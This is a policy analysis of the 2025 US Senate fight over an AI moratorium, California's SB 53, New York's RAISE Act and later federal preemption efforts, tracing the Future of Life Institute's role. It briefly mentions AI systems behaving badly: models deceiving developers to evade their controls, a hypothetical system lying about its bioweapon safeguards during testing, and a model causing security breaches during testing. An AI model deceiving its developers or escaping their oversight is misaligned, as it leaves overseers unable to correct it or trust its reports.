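Blackburn had criticized the moratorium for weeks. On Sunday, June 29, she reached a deal with Cruz that cut it to five years and was supposed to protect state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. She agreed partly because she thought it would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, which cites Politico. Trump had reportedly approved the deal.

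*The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a short analysis published that evening, argued that the deal would not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The deal listed those laws as exempt, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it would probably fail that test. The drafters might have meant the condition to cover only the last item on the list, but the comma before the condition suggested that it covered every item. R Street responded that the deal only named a few more examples of general laws that were already exempt. But the burden test was new, so on this point the deal may have protected less than the text it replaced.

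Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, June 30, while the Senate worked through dozens of amendments to the budget bill. Conservatives had started their own campaign that morning. *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, gives the fullest account. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with access to Trump's circle, asked Steve Bannon for the first hour of his show, *War Room*, to attack the compromise. Davis later claimed that 3,000 viewers had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she backed out.

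Blackburn left the deal. Bannon announced her decision on his show around 6 p.m., she confirmed it at 8, and at 9 she filed an amendment with Cantwell to delete the whole section. Her office has since disputed that Bannon persuaded her. In her statement, she repeated the argument of Arnold, Bullock and the coalition that the text could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". The two explanations are compatible, since the legal analysis gave her a reason to leave the deal, and Bannon and Davis made it safer for a Republican to do so.

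Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted for Blackburn's amendment, four Republicans could pass it. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul supported it, and Susan Collins of Maine then signed on. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had also said he opposed the moratorium. The deal might therefore have failed even if Blackburn had kept to it, though Collins came out against it only after Blackburn had abandoned it.

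Cruz's remaining hope was an endorsement from Trump. Davis said in AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) that he had texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Lobbyists heard that Trump would endorse the moratorium at 1 a.m., but he never did.

Soon after 4 a.m. on July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the section and its $500 million. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and he may have done so by mistake, according to *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025). The House accepted the Senate's bill two days later, and Trump signed it on July 4 without a moratorium.

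None of these accounts credits FLI with changing a vote. Transformer suggests that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without groups including Encode, ARI and the Institute for Law & AI. AP focuses on conservatives, and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, speaking to The Markup, credited the breadth of the coalition. FLI appears in Nguyen's article only because Van Beek told her that events "basically went down the way" Davis and Bannon described. Lobbyists seldom give others credit for a victory, so his comment is good evidence that FLI did not see itself as decisive. FLI also had reason to stay friendly with Bannon, who signed its statement against superintelligence that October.

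FLI may still have helped, since it added to the public pressure and may have reached Republican offices that would not talk to Demand Progress, though nobody has documented such a contact. But the coalition was so large that it would probably have looked much the same to Blackburn without FLI.

### Why 99 to 1 misleads

At most a handful of Republicans had publicly opposed the moratorium before the vote, but 52 voted to remove it. They included Young and Rounds, who had defended the idea, and Cruz, who had written the Senate text. By 4 a.m. the moratorium was already bound to fail, and voting to keep it would have antagonized governors and parents' groups without saving it. Cruz proposed adopting the amendment by voice vote, which would have left no count and no record of who voted which way, but Blackburn insisted on a roll call, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).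 Cruz acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to Ars Technica's *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

The amendment's sponsors did not reject preemption in principle either. Blackburn said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as her child-safety bill and a privacy law. Cantwell wanted a new federal framework. Alvarez, who opposes preemption without strong federal protections, concluded that the moratorium failed because of how Cruz had drafted it for reconciliation, not because nearly every senator opposed the idea. The broadband condition had given rural Republicans a reason to object that was unrelated to AI.

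Transformer went further, calling the result a victory for opponents of big technology companies more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium as long as it spared laws protecting children and musicians. Transformer thought Cruz would probably have won if he had targeted only laws on extreme risks, like SB 1047. That is plausible, because most of the coalition would have had no reason to fight for a law on frontier models, but it can't be tested, and a narrower ban would still have needed the parliamentarian's approval. This was the uncomfortable part of the victory for FLI, because it most wanted the states to pass laws of that kind.

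The coalition would also have struggled to agree on a federal law. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," said Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*. Within days of the vote, Guthrie said he would look for another way to override state AI laws, and House Republicans tried again in November.

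## State frontier-AI laws after SB 1047, 2025 and 2026

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote left the states free to legislate, and by the end of 2025 the governors of California and New York had each signed a law on frontier models. Both laws require large AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither includes the core provision of SB 1047, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. FLI backed California's law, but there is little evidence that it was involved in New York's.

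### What SB 53 requires

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, the best-known academic critic of the bill, was one of its three leaders. The group's final report, from June 2025, endorsed no legislation but recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", in which companies would disclose how they manage risk and outsiders would check. Wiener included the disclosure requirement in SB 53 but removed the independent checks before Newsom signed it on September 29.

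The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. It drops SB 1047's $100 million minimum training cost, so a model above the compute threshold stays covered even if computing gets cheaper. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

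A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model proves dangerous, how it protects its weights from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The company chooses its own standards but must follow them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

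A catastrophic risk, for these purposes, is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

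Developers of any size must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the nearly final bill, lists four kinds of incident:

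- theft or alteration of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

This definition matters more than the deadlines. If foreign spies stole a frontier model's weights, SB 1047 would have given the company 72 hours to report the theft, but SB 53 requires a report only if someone gets hurt. SB 53 probably would not require OpenAI to report the breaches that one of its models caused during testing in 2026 either, since they apparently injured nobody, unless the model also deceived the company to get around its controls.

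The rule on deception was new. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the example of a developer that, during routine testing, catches a system lying about how well its safeguards against bioweapon requests work. The developer would have to report the lie if it materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents from being fired for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, and large developers must run an anonymous internal channel. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers too. SB 53 does not protect the outside testers whom companies hire to look for dangerous behavior.

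The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. The attorney general can seek these fines even if no one has been hurt. Wiener had given up most of the power to act before harm occurs in SB 1047 at Anthropic's request, and SB 53 restored a limited version of it. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but these fines do not apply to them.

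### What Wiener dropped

SB 53 drops SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and its safety rules that apply before training starts. It also drops the annual audits and the identity checks on cloud customers. Wiener's office stressed that the bill created no new liability for harm. The state's technology department replaces SB 1047's expert board and recommends changes to the law's coverage each year, but the legislature can ignore them. SB 53 keeps the plan for CalCompute, which again depends on funding from the legislature.

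To reduce opposition, Wiener gave up several provisions of SB 53 in the last weeks. Until the amendments of September 5, the bill required independent audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million, set a revenue threshold of $100 million, protected contractors, and let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Wiener also agreed to bar California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves. The legislature thereby accepted the same argument against a patchwork of rules that the industry was making against regulation by California.

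Anthropic, which supported SB 53, made the best case for such a modest law. It argued that the leading developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but that competition could tempt them to cut back, and that a legal duty would hold all of them to the practice. This argument is correct but incomplete. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes a reason, and the risk of a fine for breaking a specific promise also gives it a reason to make vaguer ones.

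The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. They wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing a fine, and they worried that hackers would target the confidential summaries. They mainly objected that Wiener had set the bill's threshold by company size when a small company could build a dangerous model, as DeepSeek had shown. Newsom's own experts had warned against thresholds of this kind. The objection is sound, although many of the same critics had said a year earlier that regulation would crush small companies.

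It also applies to Newsom, because SB 53 has the two features he criticized in his veto message for SB 1047: it covers only the largest models and does not account for how people use them. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mostly in how much it requires of the companies it covers, so the veto message may not have included all his reasons.

### FLI's support for SB 53

FLI registered its support before the bill passed, and is one of more than 50 names on the September 11 list of supporters compiled by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The committee's staff quoted Anthropic's letter at length but nothing from FLI. They warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments. FLI may therefore have registered its support for an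 earlier version of the bill, which still included the audits FLI had asked for in 2024.

On October 3, Kleinman (2025) called the signing "a landmark moment" in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*. He cited the Senate's vote against the moratorium and said that red and blue states would have to keep legislating until there were strong federal standards. He claimed no credit for FLI, and FLI claimed none in its October newsletter.

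Kleinman also said that lawmakers had begun to give AI "the same safeguards that exist for every other industry", such as pharmaceuticals, aircraft manufacturers and "your local sandwich shop", though he added that more work remained. The comparison was too generous to SB 53. Federal regulators approve drugs and aircraft designs before anyone can sell them, and a health inspector can close a sandwich shop, but SB 53 gives California no comparable power over a frontier model.

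### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. It would have required them to publish a safety and security protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also would have barred them from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines would have run up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

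The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original act as also requiring annual independent audits and protecting whistleblowers. Both provisions are in an earlier draft that the New York State Senate published, but legislators seem to have removed them before the June vote.

Within days, opponents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. Hedger (2025) wrote in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, on behalf of the trade association NetChoice, that the bill blamed developers for what criminals did with their models, which he compared to blaming a carmaker when a driver speeds. But carmakers have to meet safety standards and recall defective cars, and the bill would have punished developers for neglecting their own precautions. His objection that terms like "unreasonable risk" were vague was stronger, since nobody has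 settled what precautions are reasonable for a frontier model.

Hedger also raised the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court had sided with NetChoice against a California law that made websites give opinions on whether they might harm children. The same reasoning could threaten a duty to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, although describing a company's own test results is closer to stating facts than to giving an opinion. The risk is greater for SB 53 than for the RAISE Act, because that court's rulings bind federal courts in California but not in New York.

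The AI Alliance (2025), a group of open-source developers and companies, predicted that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. As with SB 1047, the rule against unreasonably risky releases would have burdened developers of open models most. But the group exaggerated when it said that leading open-source developers could not operate in the state, because the rule would have stopped only releases that risked a catastrophe.

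### What Hochul changed

Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it in the next session, as New York governors can do. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole text with a near copy of SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that her signing memo of December 19, 2025, said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

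Governor Hochul got most of what she wanted. The amended law drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cuts the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also adopts California's definitions and $500 million revenue threshold. Bores and Gounardes had wanted to base the threshold on spending on computing power, because some AI companies raise billions from investors before they sell much. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. Such a company would have only the lighter duties under either state's law, even if it trained the most capable model in the world.

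The sponsors won some things back. Companies must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees from developers, will oversee the companies. The office can write regulations, including further reporting requirements. No California agency has this power under SB 53, and that could be the most important difference between the two laws.

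The sponsors were proudest of keeping the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which runs from when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. But they had to accept California's definition of an incident. The earlier draft counted the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, while the amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, counts theft only if it results in death or injury. Companies will therefore have to report the same small set of events to New York sooner than to California.

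Large developers must also file a statement of their owners and contacts with the new office, and may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without one. This requirement looks a little like the licensing FLI proposed in 2024, but the statement contains no evidence of safety.

Gounardes still called the amended RAISE Act the strongest law in the country. That is a fair description of its deadlines, repeat fines and rulemaking, but California's law is stronger for whistleblowers because the amended act has no section on them. The rewrite also helped supporters of state regulation in one way, by weakening the industry's complaint about conflicting state laws. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both New York's and California's ordinary deadlines.

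The bills compare as follows:

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, plus some smaller models trained on their output | Above 10²⁶ operations |
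| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a detailed safety framework and follow it |
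| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Enforcement by the attorney general | Fines of 10 to 30 percent of training cost, mostly after harm or an imminent threat; damages; court orders | Fines up to $1 million per violation | Fines up to $10 million, then $30 million | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |

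### Who pushed for the RAISE Act

There is no clear public evidence that FLI worked on the RAISE Act, though New York's lobbying filings or FLI's correspondence might show otherwise. The visible campaign for the bill came from its two sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, and from groups such as the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors said that opponents had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill.

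A week before the signing, more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill without changes, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2025). They wrote in their letter that some of them had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Yet the bill dealt only with large disasters and would have done almost nothing about a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to commit suicide. The parents may have seen it as a first step toward controlling the same companies. Their letter also shows how much support for even a bill about catastrophic risk had come to depend on concern for children.

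### Chatbots and Illinois

California dealt with chatbots in separate bills. SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against encouraging suicide. Companies must remind children that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take breaks, and must take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from them. Users injured by a violation can sue, which SB 53 does not allow. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He feared it would amount to a ban on minors using chatbots.

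In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised SB 243 and SB 53 and said it hoped the rest of the country would follow California's example. It is unclear whether FLI lobbied for either chatbot bill or had any part in Illinois's frontier law.

### A one-sentence memo to Utah

In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, tried to combine public safety and child protection in one bill, HB 286. It would have required developers of frontier models to publish a plan for each, along with summaries of their risk assessments, according to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). It would also have protected whistleblowers. Michael McKell, a Republican in the state Senate, co-sponsored the bill.

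On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". The memo did not specify an objectionable clause or a legal basis. Curi reported that the White House was also pressing Fiefia to drop the bill.

HB 286 then stalled, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The memo had no legal force, so it could have stopped the bill only by making Republican legislators unwilling to oppose a Republican president. It likely did, but this is hard to prove because bills fail for many reasons. In Virginia, Democrats shelved more than a dozen AI bills the same year, according to Pluribus News.

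The memo surprised people who had believed the administration's statements on child safety. In December, Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws which suggested that laws protecting children might be exempt, according to Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026). Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the memo was more proof that David Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech’s way", as the group's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill* reported. The White House may have objected only to the frontier rules and been willing to tolerate a bill about children alone, but people outside it had only one sentence to go on and could not tell.

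No public account of the dispute names FLI as a participant, so the dispute can't count as evidence of FLI's strategy. But it shows the limits of an approach FLI was trying elsewhere, because Fiefia's bill failed despite its Republican sponsors and child-safety section.

### The partnership with Florida

Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had a similar problem. Pluribus News reported that an AI bill of rights, one of his priorities, stalled in the legislature after opposition from the administration. DeSantis could still give orders to state agencies without a vote, and on March 9, in the last week of the regular session, FLI announced that he had directed agencies to work with it on two projects.

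One is a course to teach crisis counselors and other mental health professionals to recognize when a chatbot has contributed to a patient's distress or emotional dependency, especially in children. The other is an online form on which anyone, including parents and teachers, can report harm from an AI product to the state. Hardin (2026), in *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner*, called this the first formal partnership between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organization, which is FLI's own description. It is unclear whether the course or the form has launched.

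Like the side-effect reports that drug regulators collect, the form could reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but it can't show how common they are. If 500 parents report that a chatbot harmed their child, the state will not know how many children used the chatbot safely or how many of the 500 would have been in distress anyway. FLI's Meia Chita-Tegmark already seemed sure that chatbots cause harm, saying that evidence shows "again and again" that these systems lead to suicidal, delusional and violent thoughts. Florida plans to use the reports to guide future laws, so it will matter who analyzes them and how carefully.

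FLI had reason to like the arrangement. In 2024 it asked a Democratic governor to sign a bill about weapons and cyberattacks, and he refused. In Florida it got a Republican governor to put FLI's name on a state project. The project imposed no requirements on AI companies, so the White House had little to oppose. The lack of requirements is also a weakness. A trained counselor may well save a life, but neither project would make a company test a frontier model before releasing it.

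Aguirre called the partnership "prohuman policy in action", linking it to a declaration of 33 principles that a coalition of labor, religious, progressive and conservative groups had published a few days earlier. FLI probably hopes that people worried about chatbots will go on to support limits on more capable systems. The fight over the moratorium gives some reason to doubt that they will, since Blackburn had been willing to give up other state AI laws as long as those protecting children and musicians survived.

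FLI's move toward Republican-led states was only partial. A month before the Florida announcement, it started an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) quoted Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who sued Character.AI after her son's suicide, and promised a push for state and federal rules. Republicans controlled the legislatures in Iowa, Kentucky and North Carolina, but Democrats ran Maine, and the two parties shared power in Michigan. All five states were due to elect a US senator that November, which suggests that FLI was targeting Congress at least as much as the state legislatures.

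## Preemption attempts since July 2025

The White House made the next attempt without Congress. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate's vote, it told agencies that award AI-related funding to consider a state's AI rules when choosing recipients. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to check whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work. The plan said the federal government should respect "prudent" state laws but did not explain how to identify them. The plan did not itself withhold money from any state, and it is unclear whether FLI campaigned against its provisions on state laws.

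### A second try through the defense bill

In November, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the NDAA, the annual defense bill. Trump supported them, declaring that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The leaders do not seem to have published a text, so people outside the negotiations could not tell whether states would face another moratorium or a real national standard.

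FLI's newsletter that month, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, led with the attempt. FLI told more than 65,000 subscribers that AI companies wanted Congress to "sneak" the clause into the bill, and asked American readers to contact their representatives through an online form. This was probably grassroots lobbying, because the appeal concerned a specific proposal before Congress. Under the spending test, a charity of FLI's size can spend at most $250,000 a year on grassroots lobbying, but an email and a web form cost very little.

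FLI emphasized that the opposition ranged from Ron DeSantis to Bernie Sanders. It also said states would no longer be able to address job loss, harm to children, surveillance, discrimination or loss of control. The coalition letter FLI signed in June had not mentioned loss of control.

In an op-ed for Time, Kleinman again compared AI with other industries that must meet safety standards, including airlines, and called an exemption for AI companies "corporate welfare". Airlines are an awkward example for someone defending state laws, because federal rules govern flight safety and leave states almost no room to set their own. People accept this because the federal rules are strict. His comparison is a good argument for federal AI rules, but it also suggests that preemption might be acceptable if those rules were strict enough.

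Members of both parties objected to the preemption clause. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for it, and Congress passed the bill without it. FLI later wrote that the attempt had failed but did not claim credit for defeating it.

### What the executive order can do

As an alternative, the White House had drafted an executive order against state AI laws. The draft leaked on November 20 and then apparently went on hold, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14365, on December 11.

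Only Congress can make laws that override state laws, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb explained in *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). Trump's executive order therefore relies on actions a president can take alone, mainly suing states and attaching conditions to federal money. The Federal Register published the full text as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

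The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

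Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes the steps as a referral from Commerce, a lawsuit and then a court injunction. Under the executive order, the task force can also sue over laws that Commerce has not listed. But a state law stays in force until a judge blocks it, and the arguments named in the order are not easy to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers house breeding pigs, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. The claim that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws is difficult to support because there are hardly any federal AI regulations.

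The order's funding conditions apply to the broadband program that Ted Cruz had used for the moratorium. The administration had pushed states to choose cheaper ways of extending internet service, which left roughly $20 billion of the $42.45 billion unspent. A state with a law on the Commerce Department's list gets none of this leftover money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That qualification may matter a great deal, because Congress did not mention state AI laws when it wrote the program's rules in 2021, and during Trump's first term several courts stopped him from adding his own conditions to grants for cities that limited cooperation with immigration authorities. Cruz's version would have avoided this problem because Congress would have set the condition.

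Trump also told every agency to consider making its discretionary grants depend on a state's AI laws. A state that already had an offending law could get the money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. Governors might then have to choose between federal money and enforcing their states' AI laws.

Two other agencies must look for grounds for preemption in laws they already administer. The FCC must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This instruction is the most relevant to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure requirements. But Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, not over AI developers. The FCC's deadline starts only after the Commerce Department publishes its list. The Federal Trade Commission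 must issue a statement, which would not bind a court, explaining when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

The order contains exceptions for laws on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. The leaked draft had no such exceptions, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order's exceptions apply only to the legislation that Trump's advisers were to recommend to Congress, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

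FLI called the order an attempt at "an end-run around Congress" and "fairly weak" without congressional support. This fairly describes its legal force, but the order also served as a warning to Republican legislators about which bills would displease the president. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists direct pressure on allies in Florida and Utah as a tactic separate from the order, and that pressure probably worked faster than any lawsuit could.

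### The lawsuits

The first target was Colorado's SB 24-205, a law signed in 2024 that tries to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. It was the only state law Trump's order criticized by name. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop Colorado from enforcing it, and on April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case. The court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). This was the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026).

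xAI argued that the law was vague and burdened interstate commerce, but the government rested its complaint on the Equal Protection Clause, arguing that the law "compels discrimination", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A victory on that ground could undo other states' rules on AI bias, but it would have little effect on a law like SB 53, which is about catastrophes, not race or sex. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not confirm whether the suit was part of the work the order had started.

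Three days after the government's request, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. The parties had jointly asked for the suspension, so it is not evidence of who would have won. It is unclear whether a court later ruled on the law itself.

The administration also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which took effect on August 1. The law forbids AI tools that generate realistic images of intimate body parts not shown in the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without joining the case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). On September 4 the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months after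 it passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed the same day. The ruling left the law in force for the time being, but its reliance on xAI's delay would not help a state against a company that sued sooner.

In a third case, xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Jenner & Block report that a district court refused to block this law too and that xAI appealed. This case may matter more for frontier safety laws than the other two, because a ruling that California cannot require these summaries could help a company challenge SB 53's disclosure rules.

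FLI is not known to have taken part in any of these cases. The plaintiff in all three was a company founded by Musk, who had funded FLI's first grants and endorsed SB 1047.

### The White House writes to Congress

On March 20, 2026, Trump's advisers produced the legislative recommendations that the order required. They created no obligations, as Morgan Lewis noted in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026), but they were the administration's opening offer. The administration hoped for a law by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer.

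The White House wanted Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability and to avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In 2024, FLI had asked for nearly the opposite, proposing strict liability for the largest models and a central authority to license them.

FLI published Kleinman's reply two days later, in *Statement: Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations* (Jones, 2026). He called the recommendations a "Big Tech wish list" and accused David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, of blocking states from protecting their citizens. His central claim was that any framework "that includes federal preemption without meaningful guardrails" was not serious about protecting Americans.

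FLI was less careful in the introduction to the statement, where it wrote that "no one thinks preemption is a good idea except Big Tech", although several senators and free-market think tanks had supported it. FLI also said the White House was asking Congress to codify the moratorium. That was probably too strong, because the order barred Trump's advisers from proposing to preempt child-safety laws.

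Marsha Blackburn, who had led the successful effort to remove the moratorium, released her own federal framework in early 2026. MultiState described it as the first legislative text for Congress to consider, covering consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property. But no bill yet had support from members of both parties.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comments before the bill's formal introduction.

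Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. The 2025 moratorium would have covered nearly every kind of AI law and, in the version the House passed, would have lasted ten years.

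The draft also replaces the state duties with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have to publish a framework explaining how they judge and manage catastrophic risk, secure their unpublished model weights and respond to serious incidents. The framework would have to cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The draft defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. It also includes audits, which Wiener had cut from SB 53. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists audits among the draft's key provisions.

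A developer that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day. If a company with revenue just above $500 million failed to publish its framework for a year, the federal penalty could reach $365 million, about 73 percent of its revenue. SB 53's maximum for that one violation would be $1 million. A court might never impose the full federal penalty, but the daily fine gives a company a much stronger reason to correct a violation quickly.

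Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Either way, New York's new office would probably lose its power under the RAISE Act to write further rules for frontier developers, and no state could adopt its own development rule in response to a new kind of accident until the three years were over.

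The line between development and deployment would also cause legal disputes. If a state required companion chatbots to refuse to encourage suicide, it would say that it was regulating a product its residents use. A company could answer that the only reliable way to comply is to train the model differently, so the law regulates development. The word "specifically" favors the state, because the state's law does not mention training, but a company with good lawyers could keep the question in court for much of the three years.

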